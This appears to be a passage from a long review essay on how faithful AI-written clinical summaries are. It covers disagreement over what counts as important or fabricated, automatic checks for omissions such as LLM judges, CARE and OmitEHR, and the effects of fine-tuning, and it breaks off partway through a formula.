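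A published error rate can vary widely with the standard used. In their companion audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found that the share of notes with a reportable problem ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the standard for what to report. They did this work at Composo and build evaluation tools commercially, so they have an interest in showing that existing checks are inadequate. They have released the prompts, transcripts and audit records, so others can repeat the audit with a more lenient standard.

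### Grading importance

Fox and colleagues also measured how consistently graders rate importance. They used three grades: critical, supporting and peripheral. Their measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *o* is the share of items on which two graders agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. The correction matters when one grade is very common. If two graders each call a random 70% of items critical and the rest supporting, they agree on 58% of them without having read anything.

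Two models, successive generations of one family, graded 171 details without written guidance and agreed on 66%. The reported kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 58.7%, so

κ = (0.66 − 0.587) / (1 − 0.587) = 0.18.

Much of the disagreement was in one direction. Of the 52 details that one model labelled supporting, the other labelled 37 critical, so the two seem to have used different thresholds for "critical".

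Two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details when they used Fox and colleagues' written rubric, which grades an error by its likely effect on care and safety. The graders and the items had changed as well as the instructions, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. On a comparison closer to the original one, kappa was still between 0.50 and 0.56.

Agreement between models does not show that they set the threshold for "critical" where doctors would. The rubric made both models grade more severely. On one set of 472 details, it raised the share that one model called critical from 51% to 64%. A physician author then graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. The physician gave the same grade for 14 facts and was never more than one grade away, but agreed on only three of the seven facts that the models had called critical. Most of the disagreement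 was therefore about which facts are critical, the boundary that matters most for a weighted reward.

In a second session, the same physician graded 24 other facts, 15 of which a model had called critical. The physician agreed that three of the 15 were critical at first, and eight after reading the model's reasons. One of the five that changed was a patient's two days of heavy coughing, which the physician had first called peripheral. But the patient also had signs in the calf, and a cough together with those signs suggests a lung clot. A developer who weights facts one at a time would miss this, because the importance of the cough depends on the calf signs. A confident written argument may also have swayed the physician in some of the five cases.

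A clinician with no other part in the research applied the rubric to 12 findings from the scribe audit. Nine grades matched the existing ones and three were one grade lower. The physician author had earlier graded 20 other findings from that audit, matching 16 and grading four higher. The rubric therefore seems reproducible to within a grade. But the two clinicians graded different findings, so these figures show how well each agreed with the existing grades, not how well two clinicians agree with each other.

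*Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports interviews with ten patients and eight clinicians in Devon about what a summary should contain. Patients wanted it to cover their daily routines, the people who support them, recent upheavals in their lives, and their preferences about care. Clinicians wanted much of this too, but as a short, structured account of how the patient normally functions, with social context and emotional cues.

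The researchers turned the answers into a guideline, and eight clinicians used it to write reference summaries of 88 consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Two clinicians summarised each consultation independently. They agreed on 92.6% of the items to include and scored 0.91 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure similar to kappa but more reliable when one label is very common.

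That is excellent agreement, but before the real task, pairs of clinicians had practised on the same transcript and discussed their differences until their summaries had a similar structure and included all the patient-centred elements. The result shows that clinicians can apply a shared definition of importance consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have arrived at the same definition on their own.

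A different guideline could produce equally good agreement on different contents. The Devon patients asked for summaries to include social support, so by their standard the summary should say that the invented patient lives alone. Fox and colleagues' rubric usually ranks that detail below critical. An assistant trained on the patients' standard would keep it, but one trained on the rubric might well drop it to save space.

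Length involves a similar choice. In Shemtob and colleagues' comparison, raters thought GPT-4 omitted less than the doctors but included more unnecessary information. Which selected facts better depends on whether the reader minds a missing fact more than an unnecessary one, and a busy reader and a cautious one may reasonably disagree about that.

### Inference or fabrication

People can also disagree about whether the source supports a statement. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software, argue that strict checks count ordinary clinical reasoning as fabrication. In their example, a patient has burning pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. His doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for bacteria that cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. A competent doctor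 would still record a likely ulcer, so a checker that rejects that entry discourages good notes.

Vachhani and colleagues had a model write notes for 100 anonymised consultations and compared two judges that checked them for hallucinations. The strict judge flagged every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly. The lenient judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it could look up terms in medical vocabularies. The strict judge found an average hallucination rate of 35.2%, compared with 9.1% for the lenient judge and 10.4% for human annotators.

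This is good evidence against a very literal checker. The strict judge rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called it Zestril, a brand name for the same drug, and "postprandial" because he had said "after I eat". But few people would defend such a checker, and Fox and colleagues told their auditor to accept paraphrase. The paper does not report how much of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came from accepting synonyms and how much from accepting inferences, which are more contentious. Nor does it report whether the lenient judge and the annotators flagged the same claims, which matters because two checkers can each reject about a tenth of the claims without rejecting the same ones.

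The objection to the lenient rule is that it also lets a model write down findings that nobody made. The sample note that Vachhani and colleagues print shows how easily this happens:

- The patient said that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The note gives him a "15 pack-year history", which would mean a pack a day for all that time, although he never said how much he smoked.
- The note describes him as "Alert, in no acute distress". The lenient judge accepted this as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.
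- The assessment lists peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, before any test result. The paper's own example of an acceptable inference is "Likely PUD", and the note has lost the "likely".
- The plan adds a possible referral to a specialist and an endoscopy if symptoms persist. The doctor proposed neither, but the judge accepted the referral as standard care.

Even under the lenient rule, a judge must reject a dose with no basis in the transcript or a test that nobody mentioned, so it should still catch the endoscopy in the invented case. This requirement doesn't clearly cover examination findings, though. A normal examination is the kind of standard phrase that the rule allows, and two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited recorded examinations in notes of telephone calls. Vachhani and colleagues say that the lenient judge is no more permissive towards real fabrications, but the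 two examples in their table, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, do not appear in the note they print.

In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, almost all the family doctors said that their scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly, and they had to type that section themselves. Leaving the section blank would probably have been safer than filling it with plausible but incorrect text.

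How much inference to allow depends partly on the product. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) describes a tool for summarising existing records that is instructed to include only information present in the supplied data and to make no diagnostic or treatment recommendations. A summary written under this strict rule loses relatively little information when doctors have already recorded their interpretations in the notes. A scribe works from a conversation, and if the doctor keeps most of her reasoning to herself, the same rule would leave the assessment section nearly empty.

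The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries distinguish documented facts from generated interpretation. Under that rule, the scribe could write "likely peptic ulcer, inferred from symptoms and ibuprofen use". The doctor would know that the diagnosis was an inference, but she would still have to decide whether it was reasonable and accept or delete it.

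### Emphasis, order and tone

A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true and nothing important is missing. Here are two more summaries of the invented case:

> A 71-year-old woman bled from the stomach on day 3, and her haemoglobin fell to 9.1. The team stopped her apixaban, which she had been taking for a possible lung clot. The result of a second scan is pending.

> A 71-year-old woman has a possible lung clot and is awaiting the result of a second scan. The team stopped her apixaban on day 3, when she bled from the stomach and her haemoglobin fell to 9.1.

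The two summaries make the same claims in different orders, so they have the same claim precision and claim recall, whether or not the claims are weighted. Neither order is wrong, but the first draws the reader's attention to the danger of another bleed and the second to the danger of an untreated clot.

In a January 2024 JAMA viewpoint, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan warned that differences in a summary's length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, Goodman gave GPT-4 the same discharge documents and the same prompt more than once, and the summaries listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. In another test, summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier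 admissions changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned a suspected heart attack or pneumonia.

The second result may not be a fault. A doctor who suspects a heart attack has good reason to want the cardiac history first, just as the surgeon wanted the haemoglobin. But a summary shaped by her suspicion could seem to confirm it, when a neutral one might have made her reconsider.

Goodman's other example was a chest X-ray report that mentioned chills and a cough. The summary added "fever", which makes pneumonia look more likely. A claim-by-claim check could catch this fabrication. It could also catch the error that Kahl and colleagues describe, in which Epic's tool changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". But it would miss a change of order or emphasis, because that introduces no false claim.

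The viewpoint used a small sample of documents and did not measure whether doctors decided differently. A later test, *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), measured decisions made by models. The researchers kept the clinical details of opioid prescribing cases the same and added an intermediate option of two weeks. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 0.325, the largest drop among the models working without retrieved guidelines, and the framing effect persisted when the cases included clinical risk factors. Presentation alone can evidently change a model's decision, but this is weak evidence about doctors reading a hospital course, because the researchers changed the options and not the account of the patient.

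According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman works, the viewpoint found "no comprehensive standards" for these summaries beyond a general recognition that they should be accurate and concise. Both versions above meet that description, so developers have little to train towards.

### When the record is wrong

A faithful summary matches its source, but the source may be wrong about the patient. Suppose the woman in the invented case stopped taking metformin months ago, and nobody updated her medication list. A summary that says she still takes it is faithful but false. An assistant with only the record would need luck to write that she has stopped, which is true but contradicts the source.

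Training therefore can't simply aim at the truth, because a reward computed from the record teaches the assistant to match the record. If a developer also rewarded the assistant for correcting entries that looked implausible, it would have the same freedom to invent that caused problems in the sample note, and could also overrule a doctor.

A faithful summary can also repeat an error from an earlier one. If a scribe invents an examination in the note of a telephone call and the doctor signs it, the examination becomes part of the record. A later hospital course that mentions the examination is faithful to its source. A judge will find the claim supported, and a link will lead the reader to a genuine signed note.

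Transcripts can also contain errors. Fox and colleagues' first method of extracting facts from PriMock57's real recordings produced lists with serious uncorrected problems for 19 of 57 consultations, partly because the model turned garbled speech into confident facts. After they instructed the model to leave unclear passages unclear, fixed several other faults and deleted some disputed items, they had to discard only four lists.

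An assistant can preserve disagreements in the record. If one note lists metformin and another says the patient stopped it, a faithful summary reports both, with dates. But if every note repeats the same mistake, someone has to ask the patient. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* therefore leaves clinicians to reconcile the record with the individual patient.

Careful readers should be able to agree on facts in the record, such as whether the patient's haemoglobin was recorded as 9.1, whether the team stopped the apixaban and whether any note confirms the clot. They can agree on inferences once somebody has written down which ones to allow. They can agree on importance to within about a grade once they share a guideline and know who the summary is for. Emphasis has no comparable standard. A developer who doesn't make these choices deliberately will still make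 them by default, because the reference summaries or the judge's instructions will contain somebody's answer.

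## Can automatic checks find what a summary leaves out?

Once a hospital has decided what its summaries should contain, its developers still need an automatic check to detect when a required item is missing.

### From matching words to checking claims

The oldest automatic measures count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE is the best-known family of them. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. For single words,

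F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

The reference here is the faithful 70-word hospital course from the invented case. The omission summary gives the impression that the patient is still on apixaban and omits the second scan. It has 36 words and shares 34 of them with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 68/106, or 0.64. The version written for the family doctor contains both critical facts, but it has 60 words and shares 39, so it scores 78/130, or 0.60. A developer who chose between the two by ROUGE-1 would pick the omission summary, even though it is dangerous.

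BERTScore is meant to match words by meaning rather than spelling. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. BERTScore then pairs each word of one text with the most similar word of the other and averages the similarities. This lets "bleed" match "haemorrhage", but "started" and "stopped" also appear in similar contexts, as do 9.1 and 7.1, so they can match too. Words from a sentence the summary leaves out can also match words elsewhere in the summary. If the summary omits the second scan, done on day 6, "scan" still pairs with the scan in "first CT scan", and "day 6" pairs fairly well with "day 1".

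In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) compared such measures with experts' scores for 180 summaries of 30 patient records. The correlations were low, though BERTScore did somewhat better than the word counts. The team also tried two small open models as judges. For one summariser, these models found only two of the nine fabrications that experts had found.

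Entailment doesn't need a reference summary. The usual test checks whether the notes entail each sentence of the summary, and the omission summary passes because every sentence in it is true. A developer can also reverse the test to check whether the summary entails each sentence of the notes. This flags the missing end of the apixaban course, but it also flags the metformin, the fact that the patient lives alone, and nearly everything else in the forty notes.

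Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared several of these checks by how much reading each one creates. They adjusted each check's thresholds to meet the same targets for missed errors, then counted the sentences it flagged. For omissions, they varied only the check on whether the summary covered a sentence, while a judge always scored the sentence's importance.

| Check | Consultations: summary sentences flagged as unsupported | Consultations: source sentences flagged as omitted | Hospital stays: summary sentences flagged as unsupported | Hospital stays: source sentences flagged as omitted |
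|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning (BERT) | 86.0% | 64.8% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Entailment | 48.3% | 56.6% | 61.2% | 75.8% |
| Judge (GPT-5-mini) | 13.7% | 29.3% | 13.5% | 62.0% |

GPT-5-mini did much better. It may have been helped by the labels, which came from GPT-5, a model in the same family, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well. Using a language model as a judge doesn't guarantee better results, since an open model with 4 billion parameters had to flag every summary sentence to meet the target.

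The judge's advantage is much smaller for omissions from hospital stays, where it still flags 62% of the source. Roughly the same is true in the rest of the evidence, where judges are good at checking whether the source supports a summary but much worse at finding omissions.

VeriFact, a 2025 system, is a good example of checking support. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, it splits a text into short facts, searches the patient's record for passages relevant to each one, and checks the fact against them. CARE offers some evidence on how well a judge can do this kind of work. In 46 documents labelled by two clinicians, the judge flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they had identified as unsupported (88%). But VeriFact checks only the claims a summary makes, so it would pass the omission summary.

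In MedFactEval, senior physicians named, for each of 30 hospital patients, three facts that a good summary must include. Ten automated judges then voted on whether a generated summary included each fact, and seven physicians did the same. The judges' majority agreed with the physicians' majority at a kappa of 0.81, while a single physician's agreement with the other six averaged 0.67. On summaries from a second model, the judges' kappa was 0.75.

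The judges' task was to say whether a known fact was present. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that judges can check support, but it is better evidence that they can detect an omission when told what to check for. If a physician listed the end of the apixaban as a key fact in the invented case, the jury would very probably detect that the omission summary lacks it, but it would never check for the outstanding scan if she forgot to list it.

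### The same note with and without a fact

Fox and colleagues tested how judges do when they aren't told which fact to check. They used the transcripts to correct the flawed reference notes from their audit, then made copies with a single change each. Their evaluation set has 495 pairs, each with a flawed note and its clean version. The flawed note lacks a fact in 293 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202.

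Removing every trace of a fact was surprisingly hard because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 removal attempts failed verification. The final set therefore includes omissions where part of the fact remains.

The main score is

(share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower) + ½ × (share of ties).

A judge that always passes both notes scores 0.5, and so does one that guesses. Fox and colleagues used the same model to build eight judges, which differed in whether they checked only support or also completeness, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether they used one answer or combined eight.

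The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The lowest omission scores are a little unfair, because four of the judges had no instruction to look for missing content. But the four that had this instruction still scored only 0.54 to 0.63, so asking about omissions helps less than one would hope.

These scores also overstate how well the judges would work in a hospital, where a check has to decide whether to flag each note without a complete version to compare it with. The two yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. The best judge that gave scores barely distinguished between them, flagging 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones.

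Better instructions did not make the checks reliable. Fox and colleagues used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, reads an account of its mistakes and rewrites it. The rewritten prompts brought no improvement on consultations held back from this process. Editing a prompt by hand did help. When they told a judge from their company's own product to report clinically significant omissions, it flagged 26% of the notes with omissions instead of 13%, without raising its false-alarm rate, which was already 12% of complete notes.

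### Why an absence is hard to see

To find an omission, an automatic judge, like a human checker, has to work out what the note should have contained, because there is no suspicious sentence to start from.

The design of language models may make this worse. A model uses attention to find relevant earlier words by comparing vectors called keys, one for each word. Missing text has no key, so attention has nothing to match. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *AbsenceBench*, a test outside medicine, which Fox and colleagues summarise. Models saw an original document and an edited copy side by side. Their F1 scores for finding inserted text ranged from 86% to 99.5%, depending on the type of document, but fell by an average of 56.9% for deletions. Marking each deletion with a placeholder recovered much of the loss.

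That supports the explanation, but nobody can use the remedy on a clinical summary. Someone would already have to know that the end of the apixaban was missing to put a placeholder there. Missing information is also harder to detect in a summary than in an edited copy, because most of what a summary leaves out should be left out.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues' repair turns the question about absence into many questions about presence. Their pipeline works in four steps:

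1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes facts that the transcript doesn't support and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge looks for each remaining fact in the note.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the invented case, step 3 would check whether the summary includes the fact that the team stopped the apixaban. The omission summary leaves this out, and the fact is critical, so the pipeline would flag the summary and identify the missing fact.

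The second method does the same work in one call. During an early search, GEPA had produced a prompt instructing the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one. The prompt performed poorly at first because the judge had no room to write out these steps. Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with a large reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write to itself before answering. They flagged a note if at least two of three runs scored it below ten out of ten.

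| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more omissions and costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but it returns only a number, whereas the pipeline shows the doctor which fact to look for.

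Both methods still miss most omissions. In the Stanford pilot, physicians reported omissions in 25 of 100 drafts. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 notes leave out something important. The pipeline would flag about 62 of them, along with about 20 of the complete notes, so a flag is a good reason to look again. Of the 918 notes without a flag, about 188 would still have an omission. A doctor who sees no flag should therefore lower her estimate of the risk from 25% to only about 21%, or to about 18% with the single prompt, so she still has good reason to look for omissions.

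How many omissions the pipeline catches depends heavily on how it combines its verdicts. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers coverage by less than three percentage points, whether it is an allergy or a detail about sleep. The example of two summaries with the same F1 showed the same problem. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with omissions 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes held back for confirmation, a threshold on coverage caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms.

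Giving a judge a list of facts to check solves only part of the problem. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall rating, its score on pairs with omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. So the list accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

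Fox and colleagues built the test by listing facts from transcripts, and their pipeline does the same, so it may score well only because it works the way the test was built. Two results partly address this concern. A cruder method that also lists and checks facts, but uses its own prompts, scored about as well on the same pairs. A physician also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But that physician was an author who had designed the pipeline, and no outside clinician has judged its output.

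The thresholds also failed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of these, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. The method can therefore still work on real notes, but a hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own.

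More encouragingly, the pipeline named the verified omission in 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged. These matches were based only on comparing wording, but they suggest that the pipeline flagged most of these notes for the right reason.

### Reasoning, other models and restated facts

The eight ordinary judges had no reasoning budget and could write only a short answer. Fox and colleagues chose this setup because it resembles how companies run such checks, where cost and delay matter. But it leaves unclear whether the judges would have caught more omissions if they had been given room to reason.

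Too little reasoning partly explained why the judges missed omissions. With a large reasoning budget, a plain judge that checked completeness improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on the held-out pairs with omissions. The best hand-written prompt, which included worked examples, improved only from 0.64 to 0.65. A judge with both the pipeline's list and a large budget reached 0.70, still below the simpler pipeline's 0.79. Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions did not close.

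The choice of model mattered too. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The plain completeness judge was still worse at detecting omissions, scoring 0.68 on them and 0.96 on added or altered content. On single notes, however, it flagged 19.9% of those with omissions and only 2.1% of complete ones. No ordinary judge built on the first model had come close to this. On the held-back notes, the pipeline's lead over this judge was only 22.1% to 16.5%, at the same rate of false alarms. Gemini could not run with its reasoning switched off, so some of its advantage may come from the reasoning.

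I don't think the figures for single notes are a fixed limit on what judges can do, because a better model was somewhat useful even without a list. The gap between the two kinds of error is a more robust finding, since it appeared with both models and grew with more reasoning.

Both methods missed nearly all omissions where the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Suppose the hospital course no longer says that the team stopped the apixaban, but a line under "Follow-up" mentions that the patient has been off it since day 3. The judge finds the fact there and doesn't flag its absence from the hospital course. Of 57 omissions like this, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

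The judge is arguably right not to flag these cases, because the information is still in the summary. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor who reads only one section would miss it. Both points seem fair to me. If we leave these cases out, the pipeline's detection rate rises to about 31% and the single prompt's to about 44%, so these cases don't explain most of the failures.

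### A test on medical questions

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. They tested whether judges could tell complete chatbot answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. They tried three models with three scoring methods: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question.

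The judges' AUC, here the probability that a judge scores a complete answer above an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Random scoring would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

Even when a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning against weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A developer who counted only matching verdicts would have recorded this case as a success.

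A checklist helps only if it contains the right things. On one of the two datasets, models wrote the checklist for each question themselves, and their AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, about chance. Fox and colleagues' pipeline could take its list from a transcript, but a patient's question comes with no record of what the answer should cover. The poor results on chatbot answers therefore probably understate how well a judge could do with a hospital record.

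Some results point the other way. Fox and colleagues acknowledge one among recent studies of clinical judges, and DeLucia and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenBioLLM, an open medical model, agreed with people 89% of the time about missing content. But when DeLucia and colleagues tested the same model on a similar scale, it called almost every answer complete, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. A judge like that can still agree with people often if most answers in the test are complete, which may explain the earlier figure.

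### CARE and its guarantee

A check on forty notes needs some estimate of importance, or it will flag most of the record. CARE has a judge read each sentence of the source five times and rate both its importance and how well the summary covers it. Each rating counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the system averages the five. It then shows the sentence to the clinician if

importance ≥ τ and 1 − coverage ≥ γ.

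In the invented case, the judge might rate "apixaban stopped after GI bleed" as essential all five times, giving it an importance of 1. If the judge rated the sentence as omitted four times and partly covered once, its coverage would be 0.1 and the second value would be 0.9. With both thresholds at 0.8, CARE would flag the sentence.

Most systems choose such thresholds by trial and error. Bedi and colleagues set them with a statistical test on documents that already have labels for the true omissions. The loss for each document is

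(true omissions that CARE does not show) / (all true omissions).

With both thresholds at 0, CARE shows the clinician everything, so the loss is 0. The procedure then tries stricter pairs of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. For each pair, it tests whether the average loss could plausibly exceed a target, such as 15%, and stops at the first pair for which it can't rule that out. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that leaves the least to read. For a 15% target at 95% confidence, the test needs at least 19 labelled documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just below 0.05.

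CARE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average loss in future documents will be no more than 15%. It separately guarantees that, on average, no more than 15% of documents will contain an unsupported sentence that it did not flag. The average results met both targets across 100 random splits of each of five datasets.

No other check here offers as much, but the guarantee is an average over documents, so it does not apply to any particular patient. In the sets of long documents, 56% to 94% of documents still had at least one omission that CARE did not show. The guarantee also counts all omissions equally. If a summary has ten omissions and CARE shows nine, the loss is 10%, well within the target, even if the tenth is the end of the apixaban treatment.

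The guarantee also assumes that future documents resemble the labelled ones, so a hospital that changes its summariser or note templates may need to set the thresholds again. It covers only what the labels count as omissions. GPT-5 produced the labels, using one clinician's reference summary as a guide to what mattered. When Bedi and colleagues substituted labels from two clinicians, the loss on hospital stays was about 10% for both, but on consultations it was 6.7% for one and 21.0% for the other. These figures are rough because each set had only 15 or 16 documents, but the 21.0% figure shows how a guarantee that is valid for the original labels can fail to hold for a doctor who has a different idea of what matters.

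CARE still leaves clinicians with a lot to read. On one hospital's discharge records, which averaged 358 sentences, it showed them about 236. That may be a useful reduction, but it is far from a short list of things to add.

Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews. They highlighted 50.4% of the true omissions without it. With it, 79.0% were either highlighted by a clinician or flagged by CARE, and the reviews took no longer. The 79.0% includes any flags the clinicians ignored. Their own highlights rose only to 60.3%, which could be chance, and editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, according to an automatic check. CARE therefore showed the clinicians more omissions, but there is no good evidence yet that it improved the finished summaries.

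### OmitEHR and the habits of past clinicians

Lin and colleagues estimate importance differently, from what clinicians chose to include in their own summaries. Hospitals have years of these, written before language models were in wide use. For OmitEHR, they took 5,000 admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes. They used GPT-5-mini to label each sentence by whether the clinician's hospital course stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a much smaller model to predict from a new patient's notes which sentences a clinician would include.

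To check a draft, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. A judge looks for each of these in the draft, and the system reports the ones the judge can't find. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. A longer record hardly raises the cost, because the judge never checks more than 100 sentences.

Two clinicians labelled 300 of the sentences and agreed at a kappa of 0.65. GPT-5-mini's labels agreed less well with theirs, at kappas of 0.45 and 0.41. OmitEHR was therefore trained on noisier labels than a clinician would have given.

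The blinded review is better evidence. For each of 25 drafts, two clinicians examined the ten highest-ranked omissions that OmitEHR found and the ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance directly. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten and 3.3 of the other pipeline's, while both clinicians confirmed 2.8 of OmitEHR's and 0.7 of the other's. OmitEHR was clearly better on both measures, but the clinicians disagreed about half of the OmitEHR findings that at least one of them had confirmed.

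Every candidate came with a short explanation written by a model, which may have made some look more important than they were. Lin and colleagues also measured only whether the reported omissions were real, so OmitEHR could be right about most of its top ten and still miss the most important omission. To count the ones it missed, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

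Because OmitEHR learns from past summaries, it also learns the habits of the doctors who wrote them. If doctors at a hospital rarely recorded that a patient lived alone, OmitEHR will give a low rank to sentences that mention it, whether the doctors left it out because it didn't matter or because they were in a hurry. The method is therefore most likely to undervalue the facts that busy doctors tend to forget, which are the ones for which a check would be most useful.

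CARE and OmitEHR share another weakness, in that they can only point to sentences that somebody wrote. In the invented case, the note from day 6 might include "repeat CT done", with no result in any later note. The family doctor needs to know that the result is missing. Either system might show the sentence from day 6, and an alert reader might then ask what the scan found. But neither system can report directly that the result is outstanding, because nobody wrote that in any of the forty notes.

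## How far does fine-tuning improve fidelity?

OmitEHR uses old hospital courses to learn which facts clinicians tend to include. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of document to teach a model to write, and the model also learns the clinicians' other habits, such as writing down things that appear nowhere in the notes.

### Imitating clinicians

Suppose the woman in the invented case tells her doctor that her daughter will stay with her for the first week at home. Nobody records this, but the doctor remembers it and adds it to the hospital course. Nothing in the forty notes lets a model predict that sentence, but training still raises its probability. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training set. If three in ten reference summaries for similar patients mention a relative who isn't in the notes, a well-trained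 model will mention one about three times in ten, whether or not the patient has a relative who can help.

This would explain why, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization*, supervised fine-tuning more than doubled unsupported statements but barely changed the number of contradictions.

One way to improve fidelity is to remove unsupported statements from the reference summaries before fine-tuning. Hegselmann and colleagues tried this in 2024 with LLaMA-2 and discharge summaries. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) reports that this substantially reduced factual errors and preserved the clinical content, but that some risk of fabrication remained. Outside medicine, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on facts it didn't already know learned them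 slowly, and that as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. That result applies only loosely to summaries, because a summariser is given the notes and doesn't have to answer from memory.

Later work suggests that clean examples are not enough to prevent fabrication. MedAgent-R1 still fabricated about a sixth of its claims after supervised fine-tuning on filtered examples. Cleaning also can't add facts that the references omit. In Fox and colleagues' audit of clinician-written notes, missing facts made up more than half of the material discrepancies. If a developer deleted every unsupported sentence from those notes and trained a model on the rest, the model would still learn to omit facts.

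Word-overlap scores can hide both problems. Zeba and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 26,104 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The model's summaries reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.58 and a BERTScore of 0.91. Such scores show that a model has learned to use roughly the same words as its references. That is a real achievement for a model that has to write in a hospital's usual style, but it doesn't show that the content is faithful.

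For example, suppose the reference is the faithful 70-word hospital course plus the sentence "Her daughter will stay with her for the first week", 80 words in total. A model that writes only the faithful 70 words scores 0.93 (140/150) on ROUGE-1, while a model that also guesses the extra sentence scores 1.00. This guess happens to be true, but the model would get the same credit for learning to guess about every patient.

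Zeba and colleagues also built a fact-checker that doesn't use a language model. It splits a summary into short statements and compares them with the record using rules for negation, timing and numbers. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.82. These figures measure how well the checker classifies statements, not how faithful the summaries are.

### How training magnifies a judge's mistakes

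Training against a judge avoids the need for reference summaries, but it brings in the judge's errors. A simple formula shows what happens to them. Write *p*₀ for the model before training, *p* for the model afterwards and *s* for the judge's score of summary *y* of source *x*. In the ideal case,

*p*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(β × *s*(*x*, *y*)).

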